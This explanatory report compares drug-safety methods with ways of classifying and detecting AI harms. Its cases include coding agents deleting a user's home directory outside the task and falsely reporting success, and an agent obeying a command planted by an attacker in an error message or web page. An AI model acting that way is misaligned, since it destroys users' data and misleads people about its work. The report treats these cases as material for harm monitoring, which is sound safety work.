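There is little evidence that groups of categories are better at finding drug problems. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) draws on PROTECT, a European research project that tested signal detection methods on several databases of spontaneous reports. The guideline recommends judging a method by its sensitivity (the share of real drug reactions it flags), its precision (the share of flags that are real reactions) and its speed.

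The guideline, citing Hill and colleagues, describes preferred terms as a good choice for sensitivity and precision. It adds that no formally defined group, whether a high level term or a saved search, has proved better.

The agency does allow analysts to combine terms that are effectively synonyms. Two terms count as synonyms if someone reporting on a single patient, without a specialist's examination, might not be able to decide between them. An AI safety team could apply this test to grief and dependency by asking whether a support worker with one user's message could tell them apart.

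The FDA's reviewers are more enthusiastic about groups. They tested their searches on 459 clinical trials, using drugs already known to cause the problem in question. For each search they calculated a risk ratio:

$$RR = \frac{\text{share of patients with the problem among those taking the drug}}{\text{share of patients with the problem in the control group}}$$

A search passed if the ratio was above 1. The pass rate was 93% for the narrow searches and 94% for the broad ones, and three of the four searches with combination rules passed. But the standard is low, because a search made of irrelevant terms would pass about half the time by chance. The reviewers also haven't yet compared their groups with individual terms, which would settle the matter.

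The two agencies may both be right about their own data. An FDA reviewer looks at trials in which a rare problem may affect only a handful of patients. If coders split those cases among several preferred terms, each count is even smaller. A large database of spontaneous reports is more likely to have enough cases under each term. Public collections of AI incidents are small, so groups should help more there than in European drug safety, though this is an inference rather than a finding.

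Analysts don't always have to choose between fine categories and groups. Crooks, Prieto-Merino and Evans demonstrate a statistical method that keeps each event separate but shares information between medically related events (*Identifying adverse events of vaccines using a Bayesian method*, 2012). A simpler option is to check both the fine categories and the groups, and accept more false alarms to investigate.

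### Separate lists for medical devices

MedDRA puts causes, effects and procedures into one structure, while the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, uses separate lists. One list covers what went wrong with the device, and another covers the component involved. Three more cover the type, findings and conclusions of the investigation. The last two cover the patient's signs and symptoms and the overall impact on the patient's health.

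Suppose an infusion pump gives a patient too much of a drug. The coder records the overdelivery as the device problem, low blood pressure as the sign, and a longer hospital stay as the impact. If an investigator finds a software fault weeks later, they can add it as the cause without changing the original codes.

This is a closer model for AI than MedDRA is. A drug usually harms people while working as its maker intended, whereas a device or an AI system often harms them by malfunctioning. The same malfunction may injure one person and leave another unharmed, so a category that combined the malfunction with the injury would fit only some cases.

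Separate lists can also grow at different rates. The IMDRF (2026) release added 28 terms to the list of signs and symptoms. It revised 43 terms in the list of device problems but added none. If each category had combined a device problem with a symptom, the maintainers would have had to decide which problems to pair with each new symptom.

The comparison works less well for components. An engineer can often trace a pump's failure to a part, but tracing a bad answer to a part of a language model is much harder. For AI agents, which carry out actions as well as produce text, a useful list of components might include the model, its instructions, its tools and its permissions.

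### How AI taxonomies are arranged

Current AI harm taxonomies differ widely in structure, partly because people designed them for different purposes. The taxonomy in *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) is for a filter that checks text and images. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* is for rating harm in news reports and other accounts of incidents. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, want a general list for ethical analysis.

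| Taxonomy | Levels | What the top level separates | Categories per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AILuminate* | 3 groups, 12 hazards | Physical, nonphysical and context-dependent hazards | One per prompt |
| *SingGuard* | 8 dimensions, 27 categories, more than 80 risk types | Subjects, with one dimension for harmless content | One in the final answer |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 13 harm types, each with 5 severity levels | Types of damage | A rating for all 13 |
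| Khan and Prithula | 2 domains, 11 categories, at least 66 harm types | Harm to individuals and harm to everything else | Meant to be mutually exclusive |

The top level of *AILuminate* sorts hazards by two principles. It separates physical from nonphysical hazards by the damage they can do, and it groups sexual content and specialized advice as contextual hazards because a developer may decide that they don't apply to a product. This makes it easy to switch off those tests, but dangerous medical advice doesn't count as a physical hazard.

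The 12 hazards also overlap in subject. Hate-motivated violence comes under violent crimes, hate-motivated threats under nonviolent crimes, and dehumanizing language under hate. Counting everything related to hatred would require splitting the two crime categories more finely, then saving a search across all three.

*SingGuard* has the same problem on a larger scale. One of its 27 categories covers harassment, insults and threats, and another covers attacks on political figures, including personal threats. A threat against a senator fits both, but the filter's final answer includes only one. MedDRA would solve this by placing threats against political figures in both categories and making one primary.

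MIT's tracker avoids this problem by rating every incident from negligible to catastrophic on each of 13 types of harm, so one incident can count as both a financial loss and psychological harm. Ten of the types come from Hoffmann and Frase's taxonomy, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation. The tracker also classifies incidents separately by cause and by risk domain, which makes it the closest of the four to the IMDRF's approach.

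But the lowest rating, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a reader can't tell a minor financial loss from none, or from a loss the news report didn't mention. MIT also warns that ratings of single incidents don't capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses from automation.

Khan and Prithula pay the most attention to how a taxonomy grows. They intend the domains and categories to stay fixed while new harm types are added under them, each with its own code. They also keep a separate list of those who can suffer harm, from living people to ecosystems, and treat reversibility and duration as attributes of a harm. These are good ideas that a team could adopt without the whole scheme.

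The execution is less convincing because some categories repeat information from the separate list of victims. Fraud appears once under economic and corporate harm and again under individual financial harm, so the category already shows who the victim was. "Harm to Animals" also names the victim.

Khan and Prithula tested each category by asking whether removing it would make some ethically important harm impossible to express. This test shows whether a category is needed, but two needed categories can still overlap. They also mapped the taxonomy to the harms in more than 1,500 AI incidents and to the plots of 16 works of science fiction. The taxonomy is too new for anyone to know whether its upper levels will stay fixed.

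### An agent deletes a home directory

Here is an invented case to try these structures on. A user asks a coding agent to clear some old files from her laptop. The agent runs a delete command on the wrong folder and erases her home directory, which contains all her personal files. She has no backup. The agent then reports that it has freed 40 gigabytes of space.

A coder using the *AILuminate* list would find no category for this. The closest is nonviolent crimes, which includes vandalism and hacking, but a response violates that category only if it enables, encourages or endorses a crime, and nobody committed one here. The privacy category covers revealing personal information, not losing it. The agent's message is harmless as text, so the correct label is "acceptable". *AILuminate* is a benchmark for chatbots, so this isn't a flaw in it, but a company that reused its list for agents would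 not record the harm.

*SingGuard*'s "Agent safety" dimension covers attempts to extract an AI system's hidden instructions or manipulate its behaviour. It doesn't cover damage that an agent does to its user, though a hurried coder might choose it for that. In Khan and Prithula's scheme, "Loss of Business Data" would fit if the files belonged to a company. For family photographs, the coder would have to choose between "Loss of Money and Assets" and "AI and Automation Harm".

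Separate axes make the case easier to describe. The table also shows two variations on it.

| Axis | Original case | Hidden instruction | Company server |
|---|---|---|---|
| System action | Deleted files outside the task | Deleted files outside the task | Deleted files outside the task |
| Cause | Wrong folder in the command | Agent obeyed text planted in a web page | Wrong folder in the command |
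| Intent | Nobody meant harm | An attacker meant harm | Nobody meant harm |
| Person harmed | The user | The user | Her employer |
| Effect | Permanent loss of files | Permanent loss of files | Half a day's work to restore a backup |

The team that sets the agent's permissions would count all three cases together, because a limit on deletion might have prevented each of them. The security team would look for the one that involved an attacker. Someone who handles compensation would care most about the two permanent losses. With a single list, coders would need a separate category for each combination, or would have to choose which of these teams to serve.

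The axes also separate the agent's action from its cause. The deletion usually appears in a log the same day, but finding out why it happened may take weeks. The coder can record the cause as "unknown" and update it later.

Companion grief differs from the deleted directory on these axes, although both involve a loss that the user didn't choose. In the grief case, the system took no harmful action, and the company caused the loss by withdrawing a model. The system-action axis therefore needs a value for "none", distinct from "unknown".

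### How much to ask of the coder

Separate axes can describe many combinations with few definitions. Five axes with eight values each need 40 definitions and allow 32,768 combinations. However, the coder has to make five decisions about each report. If two coders agreed on each axis 90% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all five for only 59% of reports. In MIT's pilot, even reviewers with a background in AI research had poor agreement on severity, so an extra axis may add more noise than information.

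Linking terms to classes in advance, as MedDRA does, adds no work for the coder. But a link can only record what is true of every case under a term. Hepatitis B is always an infection that involves the liver, so its two classes can be fixed once. A directory may be deleted by accident or in an attack, and an analyst can't determine which from a link attached to the term "deleted files outside the task".

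This suggests that the maintainer should assign whatever follows from a term's meaning, and the coder should record whatever varies from case to case. For example, the maintainer could permanently link "Deleted files outside the task" to two groups, one for destructive actions and one for actions beyond the user's instructions. The coder would then record the cause, the intent, the person harmed and the effect.

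Even those four may be too many for a busy support desk. The desk should record the person harmed and the effect first, because the user who writes in knows both and may be hard to reach later. An engineer can add the cause and the intent from the logs, if the company keeps them.

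## Detecting a harm that has no category yet

After coding and grouping a set of reports, an analyst still has to notice when something in them is new. Drug-safety specialists call this signal detection. Their usual statistical method compares counts in existing categories, so it can miss a harm that has no category. Finding such a harm requires rereading the text of the reports, and language models can now do much of that reading.

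### Comparing one product with the rest

A database of spontaneous reports doesn't include people who used a product without trouble, so an analyst can't use it to calculate how common a harm is. But the analyst can check whether the harm makes up a larger share of reports about one product than of reports about all other products. This comparison, called disproportionality analysis, requires only four counts.

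| | Reports of this harm | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| This product | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the harm's share for this product by its share for the rest:

$$PRR = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the harm makes up the same share of both sets of reports. A common rule flags a product and a harm if the ratio is at least 2, at least three reports mention both, and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. The statistic measures how far the counts are from those expected if the product made no difference. It would reach 4 by chance less than one time in 20.

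Most flags aren't discoveries. When researchers tried this rule on 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain, they got 481 flags. About 70% were for reactions doctors already knew about, and 13% were probably caused by the disease being treated. Only 17% needed further evaluation. The European Medicines Agency has a separate term for a purely statistical result like this, a "signal of disproportionate reporting".

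Suppose a regulator collects reports about AI products. It has 1,000 reports about companion apps, of which 12 mention grief, and 40,000 about other products, of which 60 mention grief. The shares are 1.2% and 0.15%, a ratio of 8, and chi-squared is about 61, so grief easily satisfies the rule.

Suppose instead that the regulator's list has no category for grief, and coders spread the same reports evenly over six labels, such as dependency, anxiety, sleep problems and broken features. If those labels contain nothing else, each has 2 of the 1,000 companion reports and 10 of the 40,000 others. The ratio for each label is still 8, and chi-squared is still about 10. But each label has only two companion reports, so none passes the rule.

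Splitting the reports this way mostly delays detection. If the 12 reports arrived evenly over a year, a single grief category would have its third report after three months, while each of the six labels would take a year and a half to reach three. The regulator could lower the minimum to two reports, but with a long list of categories that would produce many more false alarms.

In practice, a label usually already contains other reports, which makes the new harm harder to detect. Suppose the coders put every grief report under "general frustration", which already accounts for 30% of the reports about companion apps and 30% of the rest. Adding the 12 grief reports about companion apps and the 60 from the rest raises the ratio of those shares from 1 to only 1.03. Ten times as many grief reports in both groups would raise it only to 1.33.

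Drug-safety data get split across separate terms. Schroll and colleagues cite a comparison in which 315 terms from the older WHO-ART list corresponded to 943 MedDRA preferred terms, about three each. A saved search can regroup the terms, but someone must first realise that they belong together. In 2014, Dupuch and colleagues noted that MedDRA's saved searches still left out several important safety topics.

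### A syndrome scattered over several terms

The heart drug practolol, sold in Britain as Eraldin from 1970, caused a combination of problems that doctors had never described before. *Adverse Reactions and the Community* (Teeling Smith, 1982) describes how doctors reported an unusual rash first, then eye damage, and finally intestines blocked by sclerosing peritonitis, a thickening of the lining of the abdomen.

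The Committee on Safety of Medicines, which monitored drugs in Britain, became aware of possible skin and eye disorders in June 1974. It had received earlier reports of adverse reactions, but a minister later told Parliament that these were "not of a nature to cause serious concern", according to Hansard, the official record of debates. By the end of 1974 the manufacturer had 164 reports and wrote to all doctors. It withdrew the tablets in September 1976.

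Figures in Hansard (1978) show that the syndrome appeared as several separate problems. By November 1978 the committee had 2,185 reports. Of these, 1,256 mentioned skin reactions, about 1,130 eye damage, 309 deafness, 197 sclerosing peritonitis and 589 other problems. That makes about 3,480 mentions, or 1.6 per report, so many patients had more than one of these conditions.

A table of counts by term doesn't show which symptoms occurred in the same patient. Many drugs cause rashes, so a doctor or regulator could easily think nothing of one more. A patient with a strange rash, damaged eyes and a blocked intestine is much harder to dismiss. According to Teeling Smith, individual doctors' case reports first revealed the danger, as they had with thalidomide in 1961.

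Once doctors named the syndrome, analysts could count it. MedDRA now has the preferred term "oculomucocutaneous syndrome", which refers to the eyes, mucous membranes and skin. *Comprehensive analysis of cefuroxime-associated adverse events* reports a disproportionality signal in a Japanese database for this term with an antibiotic.

The delay had other causes besides the missing category. The peritonitis began an average of 201 weeks after the patient started the drug, according to *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction* (2007), so few cases could have existed in the first years. *Testing times*, a study of the disaster, blames a "culture of reluctant regulation", in which British regulators trusted new drugs and wanted certainty before withdrawing one. A better list of terms would not have changed that attitude, and it's impossible to tell how many months the scattering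 added to the delay.

The case still suggests that analysts can usefully look for pairs of labels that appear in the same report more often than chance would predict, even if nobody has a name for the combination. In AI data, one such pair might be sleeplessness and a complaint about an update. This check requires a scheme that lets coders give a report more than one label.

### Building categories from Reddit posts

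Another approach is to set the existing categories aside and build new ones from the text. Rowe and colleagues did this in the study, published in October 2026, that named companion grief. They began with 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A small language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, then worked through them in five steps:

1. It kept the posts that described a harm from AI, about 575,000 of them.
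2. It summarised each post and extracted short concepts from the summary, such as "API token leaks" or "black box user experience". This produced 1.6 million concepts.
3. It merged concepts that meant the same thing, 200 at a time, until 43,000 were left.
4. It received the 20,000 most common of these in a single prompt and arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
5. It read every post again and assigned it to one or more of these categories.

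All this cost about $3,500, including a trial run on the first 12 months of data. A company could afford to repeat it every few months.

To test the first step, two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had kept and 50 that it had rejected. The model was right about 84 of the 100. Precision was 0.70, so 30% of the posts it kept were not about AI harm. Recall, the share of posts about AI harm that it kept, was 0.97.

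The recall figure is too high because the model had kept half of the posts in the test sample but only one in ten in the full data. The published figures imply that 1 of the 50 rejected posts in the sample was a harm post. If that 2% error rate holds for all 5.2 million rejected posts, the filter missed about 100,000 harm posts and its true recall is nearer 80%. This estimate is rough because the error rate depends on a single post.

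The low precision also matters. The researchers expected the last step to remove irrelevant posts, but only 21,629 ended up in "Other". If 30% of the 575,000 posts are irrelevant, there are over 170,000 irrelevant posts in total. Many of the remaining irrelevant posts probably went into categories for minor complaints. The largest category, "User Frustration and Dissatisfaction", applies to 45% of all posts, and the researchers consider much of it routine product feedback.

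Next, they compared the result with MIT's taxonomy of 24 AI risks, which experts had compiled from published research. Two researchers judged whether the Reddit taxonomy covered each risk.

| Result | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 13 | Fraud, false information, unfair discrimination |
| Partly covered | 8 | Cyberattacks and weapons, loss of human agency, governance failure |
| Not covered | 3 | Concentration of power, environmental harm, AI welfare and rights |

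Some of these judgements are generous. "Exposure to toxic content" counts as covered, although the closest subcategories are about self-harm, deepfakes and biased recommendations. But the Reddit taxonomy is more detailed on topics users discuss a lot. It divides privacy into leaks of personal data, leaks of company data, use of data for training without consent, and surveillance. This division is useful to a company because these problems need different remedies.

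### What the Reddit posts revealed

Rowe and colleagues examined three kinds of harm that grew faster than the dataset as a whole. Posts about the privacy and security of AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, as more people began using agents that could control a computer. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their home directory, as in the invented case above. Another agent hit an error while installing software and ran a command from the error message to try to fix it. An attacker had planted the command, which gave them access to the user's computer.

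Many users also couldn't tell what an agent had done. Some agents reported success when they had failed. One user found out only by testing that a system the agent had called "fully set up" did not exist. A taxonomy that records only the damage would miss this problem. The researchers recommend action logs, requests for confirmation and a way to undo changes.

The second kind of harm was the burden of adopting AI too early at work. Employees described managers who didn't understand the limits of AI tools but required staff to use them and left staff to correct the output. Posts in the subcategory "Misleading AI Capabilities and Vendor Hype" grew steadily as a share of the data.

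But that subcategory's definition is about exaggerated marketing. It doesn't mention managers or extra work, and none of the other 46 subcategories is specifically about premature adoption. So even in a taxonomy built from users' own words, a new workplace harm ended up under a neighbouring label, and the researchers had to read samples of the posts to find it.

The third was grief over AI companions. Posts about it came in bursts that coincided with product changes, and over half came from three communities, two about ChatGPT and one about Character.AI. The researchers point out that the effect of each change was visible in the data within days, much sooner than a periodic revision of an expert taxonomy could have picked it up.

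That is true in hindsight, but the researchers built the final taxonomy from all 18 months of posts at once. They didn't test whether a team running the same steps in August 2025 would have created a grief category from the posts available then. A fair test would rerun the steps on the posts available at the end of each month and record when the category first appeared.

The growth figures may overstate how fast harms grew, because the researchers chose the 1,000 communities by how much their members discussed AI harm in May and June 2026. That could have left out communities where people complained a lot in early 2025 and then lost interest. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, which is one of several biases in who reports harm.

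### Clustering chatbot conversations

Chatbot companies have another source of free text, the conversations themselves. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to find patterns in conversations with its chatbot Claude. A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Software converts the answers into numerical vectors and groups similar ones into clusters. A model then names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy. Analysts see the clusters rather than the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

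In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, the researchers had chosen the topics in advance, so the test shows that Clio can recover a dataset's main topics, but not how often it would find a small, unexpected one.

Clio's best result resembles the practolol case. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a filter that checked them one by one would not have flagged them. Clio put them in one large cluster, and staff who investigated found a network of automated accounts and banned it. In October 2024, Anthropic launched a model that could operate a computer. It knew its list of risks would be incomplete, so it also ran Clio after the launch.

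Clusters can also show where existing filters fail. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for clusters where the ratings and Anthropic's filters disagreed. The filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text and often flagged harmless statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. The results depended on how a researcher worded a question. Nobody could read the conversations behind a cluster, so errors caused by the wording were hard to catch.

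Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for the problem in each conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong. It advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable". It also warns that the names given to these groups tend to exaggerate. For example, a name may describe Claude's agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy".

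Clustering can recreate the splitting problem. According to Anthropic, small differences in how Claude describes a behaviour can divide one topic among several clusters, and the tool may also merge small clusters that have little in common. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for understanding what each category contains. That seems right, so a team that discovers a harm through clustering still has to define a category for it before tracking it over time.

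Grief would be a hard case for this tool. Anthropic has published figures on how accurately it identifies the topics of conversations, but not on how accurately it judges users' emotions. The tool also analyses only what people type into Claude. Someone whose companion has disappeared may stop using the product, and the logs would then show only that they had left, even if they wrote about their grief on Reddit.

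### Why discovery can't replace expert lists

Rowe and colleagues' program can build a taxonomy from real experiences for a few thousand dollars, but they present their method as a complement to expert lists, not a replacement. The evidence supports them, because both tools depend on many people writing about similar things.

Severe harms can pass that test only if they are common enough. The Reddit taxonomy has a subcategory for mental health crises and self-harm, with 5,393 posts. But more than half of the 43,000 merged concepts were too uncommon to reach the step that built the categories. The researchers found posts related to the risks their taxonomy missed, but too few to justify a category.

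Suppose one conversation in a million gives someone real help with a biological weapon. A random sample of 250,000 conversations has a 22% chance of containing at least one. Even if the sample does contain one, the tool will not report it as a cluster, because it drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts.

Anthropic removes these minimums when it uses the tool for its own safety investigations, which makes small groups of abusers easier to find. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say the tool is not useful for rare but very consequential patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. To protect privacy, Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially for outside researchers. This is reasonable, but it will make rare harms even harder for them to find.

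Drug safety has the same difficulty with rare harms. Teeling Smith cites calculations for a disorder that strikes one person in 100,000 each year without any drug. If a drug adds one case per 500 patients, researchers need about 4,000 patient-years of follow-up to detect the increase. If it adds one case per 50,000, they need more than 1.5 million.

For example, researchers monitored thousands of users of the arthritis drug benoxaprofen and found three cases of liver damage, where they would have expected two without the drug. One extra case did not justify a warning. Meanwhile, the British regulator had received 3,500 spontaneous reports, including 61 deaths, about half of them from liver failure. It acted on those reports and had the drug suspended in August 1982.

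Venning (1982) writes that an anecdotal report, perhaps of a single case, is often the first warning of a serious reaction to a new drug. An AI company should therefore have a person read every report of a death, a serious injury or help with a weapon as soon as it arrives, without waiting for two more like it or for a cluster.

More data would help less with harms to society as a whole. Over 70% of the posts in the Reddit study describe a harm to the person writing. People post about a lost job or a leaked password, but few have a personal story about the concentration of power, which is also hard to connect to a particular AI product. Researchers could track environmental harm better by measuring electricity and water use than by reading complaints.

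An expert list can include a category for each of these harms before anyone has reported a case. A count of zero in that category is then evidence that the harm is absent, provided someone has looked for it. A missing cluster is much weaker evidence, because the harm may have been too rare to form one, or the software may have merged it with something else.

Expert lists have the opposite weakness. Those that Rowe and colleagues reviewed had no direct equivalent of companion grief. A sensible arrangement is to keep the experts' categories for rare and society-wide harms, and to run a discovery tool regularly on new reports, starting with those in "other". The team should also find out how many reports of a harm its tool needs before it creates a category. It could test this by taking a known harm and removing reports of it until the tool no longer creates one. Neither Rowe and colleagues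 nor Anthropic has published that number.

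## Why reports of harm are a biased sample

A harm enters a database only if somebody notices it, blames it on a product and reports it. Each step loses more cases of some harms than of others. Drug-safety researchers have measured several of these losses. AI incident records probably have all of them, plus others that come from relying on the news.

### Harms that nobody reports

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions, in settings such as hospitals and general practices. It calculates the percentage of these reactions that never reached the official reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

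The range of underreporting rates causes more trouble than the median. If 94% of cases went unreported for every harm, an analyst could multiply each count by about 17. But the right multiplier is under 6 when 82% of cases go unreported and 50 when 98% do, so two harms with the same number of reports could differ ninefold in how often they happen.

Serious drug reactions often go unreported too. In general practice studies, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospital studies it was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, were reported to the national programme over six years. The same review cites an Australian centre that had reports for 71.6%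 of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so reporting depends a lot on where the patient is treated.

Some kinds of underreporting don't distort the proportional reporting ratio from the previous section. If users of companion apps report everything half as often as other people, grief still makes up the same share of their reports. If people rarely report grief about any product, its share falls by roughly the same factor for companion apps and for other products, so the ratio changes little. The ratio is misleading when people report a harm more readily if it comes from one product than if it comes from others.

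There seems to be no equivalent of the 94% figure for AI, but the direction of the bias is easier to guess. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, points out that incident records favour acute and legally visible events. Dependency on a chatbot builds slowly and rarely produces a single event that a journalist could write about, and the user may not think of it as a harm.

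### Publicity and old cases

A safety warning can change what doctors report about a drug without any change in the drug's effects. To test this, researchers compared reports in the French national database before and after four safety alerts. Before the alert about pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, the database had no reports linking it to heart valve damage. Afterwards it received 63, including five about cases that had occurred before the alert. The publicity distorted the trend, but it also brought in cases that doctors had recognized but not reported, or had not connected with the drug.

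Publicity about one product can also increase reports about similar ones. After the maker of the cholesterol drug cerivastatin withdrew it, reports of severe muscle breakdown with other statins rose from 25 to 63. The reporting odds ratio, a close relative of the proportional reporting ratio, rose from 5.8 to 9.4, although the margins of error overlapped.

Later research found less over-reporting due to publicity. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* examined 31 drugs that had been the subject of US alerts. Reports rose for 11 and fell or stayed the same for 20. The study concludes that publicity does not cause over-reporting in that database. That conclusion is too strong, because the study also found that a few alerts had a strong and immediate effect, and an average over 31 drugs can't rule out a large distortion for one of them. *Conducting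 and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* is more cautious. It says that recent studies have found the problem less serious, and suggests comparing reports before and after the publicity.

Publicity distorts report totals more for new products than for old ones. When a television programme led to a burst of reports about antidepressants, the older drugs' totals changed little because they already included years of reports. Escitalopram had only recently gone on sale, so even a few extra reports increased its total by a large proportion. Most AI models are also new, so their totals are just as easily distorted.

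Analysts of AI incident data first have to separate the date of a harm from the date it was recorded. In mid-September 2026, the AI Incident Database listed two cases of American police officers who had used a network of licence-plate readers to track women. One case involved a recent guilty plea, and the other an arrest that a local broadcaster had reported in October 2022. Another entry from the same week concerned a knife attack in Zurich in October 2024, which was back in the news because the attacker was on trial. Counting by date of entry would make all three look like harms from September 2026.

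In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) could date 1,036 of 1,901 incidents by when the harm began. For the other 865, they had only the date under which a database had listed the incident.

Withdrawing GPT-4o affected its users all at once, so the bursts of grief posts on Reddit are what one would expect even without news coverage. Posts that describe an older loss for the first time would be better evidence that publicity prompted people to report, as the five old pergolide cases were.

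### The supposed peak after launch

In 1984, J.C.P. Weber described how reports of reactions to a group of anti-inflammatory drugs in Britain peaked near the end of the drugs' second year on the market and then declined. In Weber's account, the decline came from mild reactions, while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. British guidelines at the time called for doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for two years, which may have produced much of the pattern. Many later papers treated this "Weber effect" as a general rule, though Weber's claim was narrower.

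Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, tested the rule on 62 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2006 and 2010, using 334,984 reports over up to four years per drug. The typical drug's reports rose for about nine months and then stayed level. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to check for a decline after the second year, only six showed a significant one.

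This is good evidence against a universal curve, but it has limits. The researchers had no figures on how much each drug was used, so a steady number of reports could hide a falling rate per patient if sales were still growing. They cite an FDA study that adjusted for use and also found no such peak. They included only drugs with at least 1,000 reports, which may have excluded drugs that doctors soon stopped reporting on. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., a private company.

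The effect does appear for some drugs. *Diverging Safety Signals* found that reports peaked at the end of the second year for one of three spinal muscular atrophy drugs in the European Union. So analysts have no standard curve for correcting early reports and no good reason to dismiss them as the usual attention a new product gets.

The decline in Weber's curve is more worrying for AI than the rise, because journalists prefer what is new. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database. Growing public attention leads people to report more incidents, but as AI becomes routine, each incident gets less coverage. The paper suggests that the second effect is much larger. If so, the hundredth case of a chatbot giving someone bad medical advice may never be recorded, and a falling count would be poor evidence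 that chatbots had improved.

### Duplicates and entries that stand for thousands

A doctor, a patient and a drug company may each report the same reaction, and those three reports are enough to meet the three-report minimum in the common rule for flagging a signal. *‘Extreme Duplication’ in the US FDA Adverse Events Reporting System Database* (Hauben, Reich and colleagues, 2007) describes a large signal made up mostly of duplicate reports, which the researchers' commercial software was supposed to remove but had missed.

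*Performance of probabilistic method to detect duplicate individual case safety reports* describes software that compares drugs, reactions, ages, dates and other details to find probable duplicates. It flagged 2.5% of all reports in the World Health Organization's database, but 11% of those from published literature, 5% of those about deaths, and only 0.5% of those from patients and other non-professionals. Duplicates therefore inflate the counts of published cases and deaths the most. When national centres checked the flagged reports, between 38% (Denmark) and 89% (Spain) of the confirmed duplicates were new to them.

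AI databases are designed to deal with part of this problem. The AI Incident Database files news reports under incidents. By September 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1697 and its report numbers 7977, or nearly five reports per incident, so counting reports mostly measures press coverage.

Combining databases reintroduces duplicates. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* analysed 9,705 entries from three repositories and treated each entry as one observation, so an event listed in all three could count three times. Allmendinger and colleagues merged matching records from the same three repositories and counted 9,001 incidents. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor, so trends in the combined total largely follow trends in the monitor's data.

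A single entry can also represent many cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found two incidents in 2024, with one case each, and 12 in 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total. Nearly all of the 2025 cases must come from three composite entries, one of which was based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The count grew sixfold when measured in incidents but at least 5,000-fold when measured in cases, so a database should store both the number of events and the estimated number of people.

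### Counts without users

The same framework separates three quantities that a raw count mixes together. They can be written as a product:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per unit of exposure} \times \text{share recorded}$$

Suppose recorded incidents double in a year while use triples. If the share of incidents that gets recorded hasn't changed, harm per use has fallen by a third. But if that share has halved because journalists have lost interest, harm per use has risen by a third, even though the recorded count is the same.

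For drugs, sales give a rough measure of exposure. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the adverse reactions that an active study found per 10,000 daily doses used. The gap between the two rates estimates under-reporting.

AI use has no standard dose, since one conversation may be a single question about the weather and another may last all night. The framework therefore has the analyst write a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For companion grief, the question might be "Among adults who talk to a companion app every week, how many grieve for more than two weeks after a product change, per year?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately and compares their trends. The framework calls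 a problem "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling.

Under the framework, analysts should not classify a trend when the plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100. This rule will often apply, because AI companies rarely publish suitable usage figures. Comparing trends also cancels out only the reporting biases that stay constant, and news coverage of AI changes over time.

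### How one product can hide another

A ratio that compares one product with all the others depends on what is reported about the others. In the earlier invented example, the ratio for grief and companion apps was 8. Suppose the maker of a popular general chatbot retires a model, and the database receives 10,000 reports about that chatbot, 2,000 of them about grief.

| Products | Grief reports | All reports | Grief share |
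|---|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | 12 | 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Other products, without the notorious chatbot | 60 | 40,000 | 0.15% |
| The notorious chatbot | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| Other products, with the notorious chatbot | 2,060 | 50,000 | 4.12% |

The ratio for companion apps falls from 8 to about 0.3. The apps haven't changed, but they now appear to cause less grief than the average product, an effect drug-safety specialists call masking.

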